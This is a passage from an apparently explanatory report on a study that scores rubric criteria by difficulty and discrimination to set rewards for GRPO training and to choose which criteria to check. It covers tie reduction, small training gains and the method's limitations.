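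| Moderate and vague (b = 0, a = 0.5) | 40% | 60% | 84% | 93% |
| Hard and sharp (b = 2.5, a = 2) | 0% | 0% | 16% | 84% |

The moderate, sharp criterion separates the two weaker responses well but is useless for separating the two stronger ones, and the hard criterion does the reverse. How well a criterion separates candidates therefore depends on its difficulty relative to their quality, so a rubric can work on a mixed list and fail on a list of strong candidates.

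A small network predicts a and b from the prompt and the wording of the criterion, and it is updated on the latest verdicts after each training step. A response's reward is the quality that best explains its full pattern of verdicts, so two responses that meet the same number of criteria can receive different rewards. In tests with three policies and four datasets, this method produced 2% to 58% fewer tied pairs than adding up points.

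The effect on training was mixed. The trained Qwen3.5-4B policy met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than one trained on ordinary rubric scores. For two other policies, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each result comes from a single training run.

Yazdani and colleagues also used the model to choose which criteria to check first. They measured what share of the criteria each method could skip while keeping GRPO's advantages close to those from the full rubric. Random selection could skip 10%, selection by discrimination alone could skip 13%, and selection that also used difficulty and the estimated quality of the current responses could skip 21%.

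The method can't add a harder criterion once every response meets all the existing ones. It also assumes that better responses are always more likely to meet a criterion, so the parameter *a* is never negative. If worse responses are more likely to meet a criterion, meeting it still raises the estimated quality.
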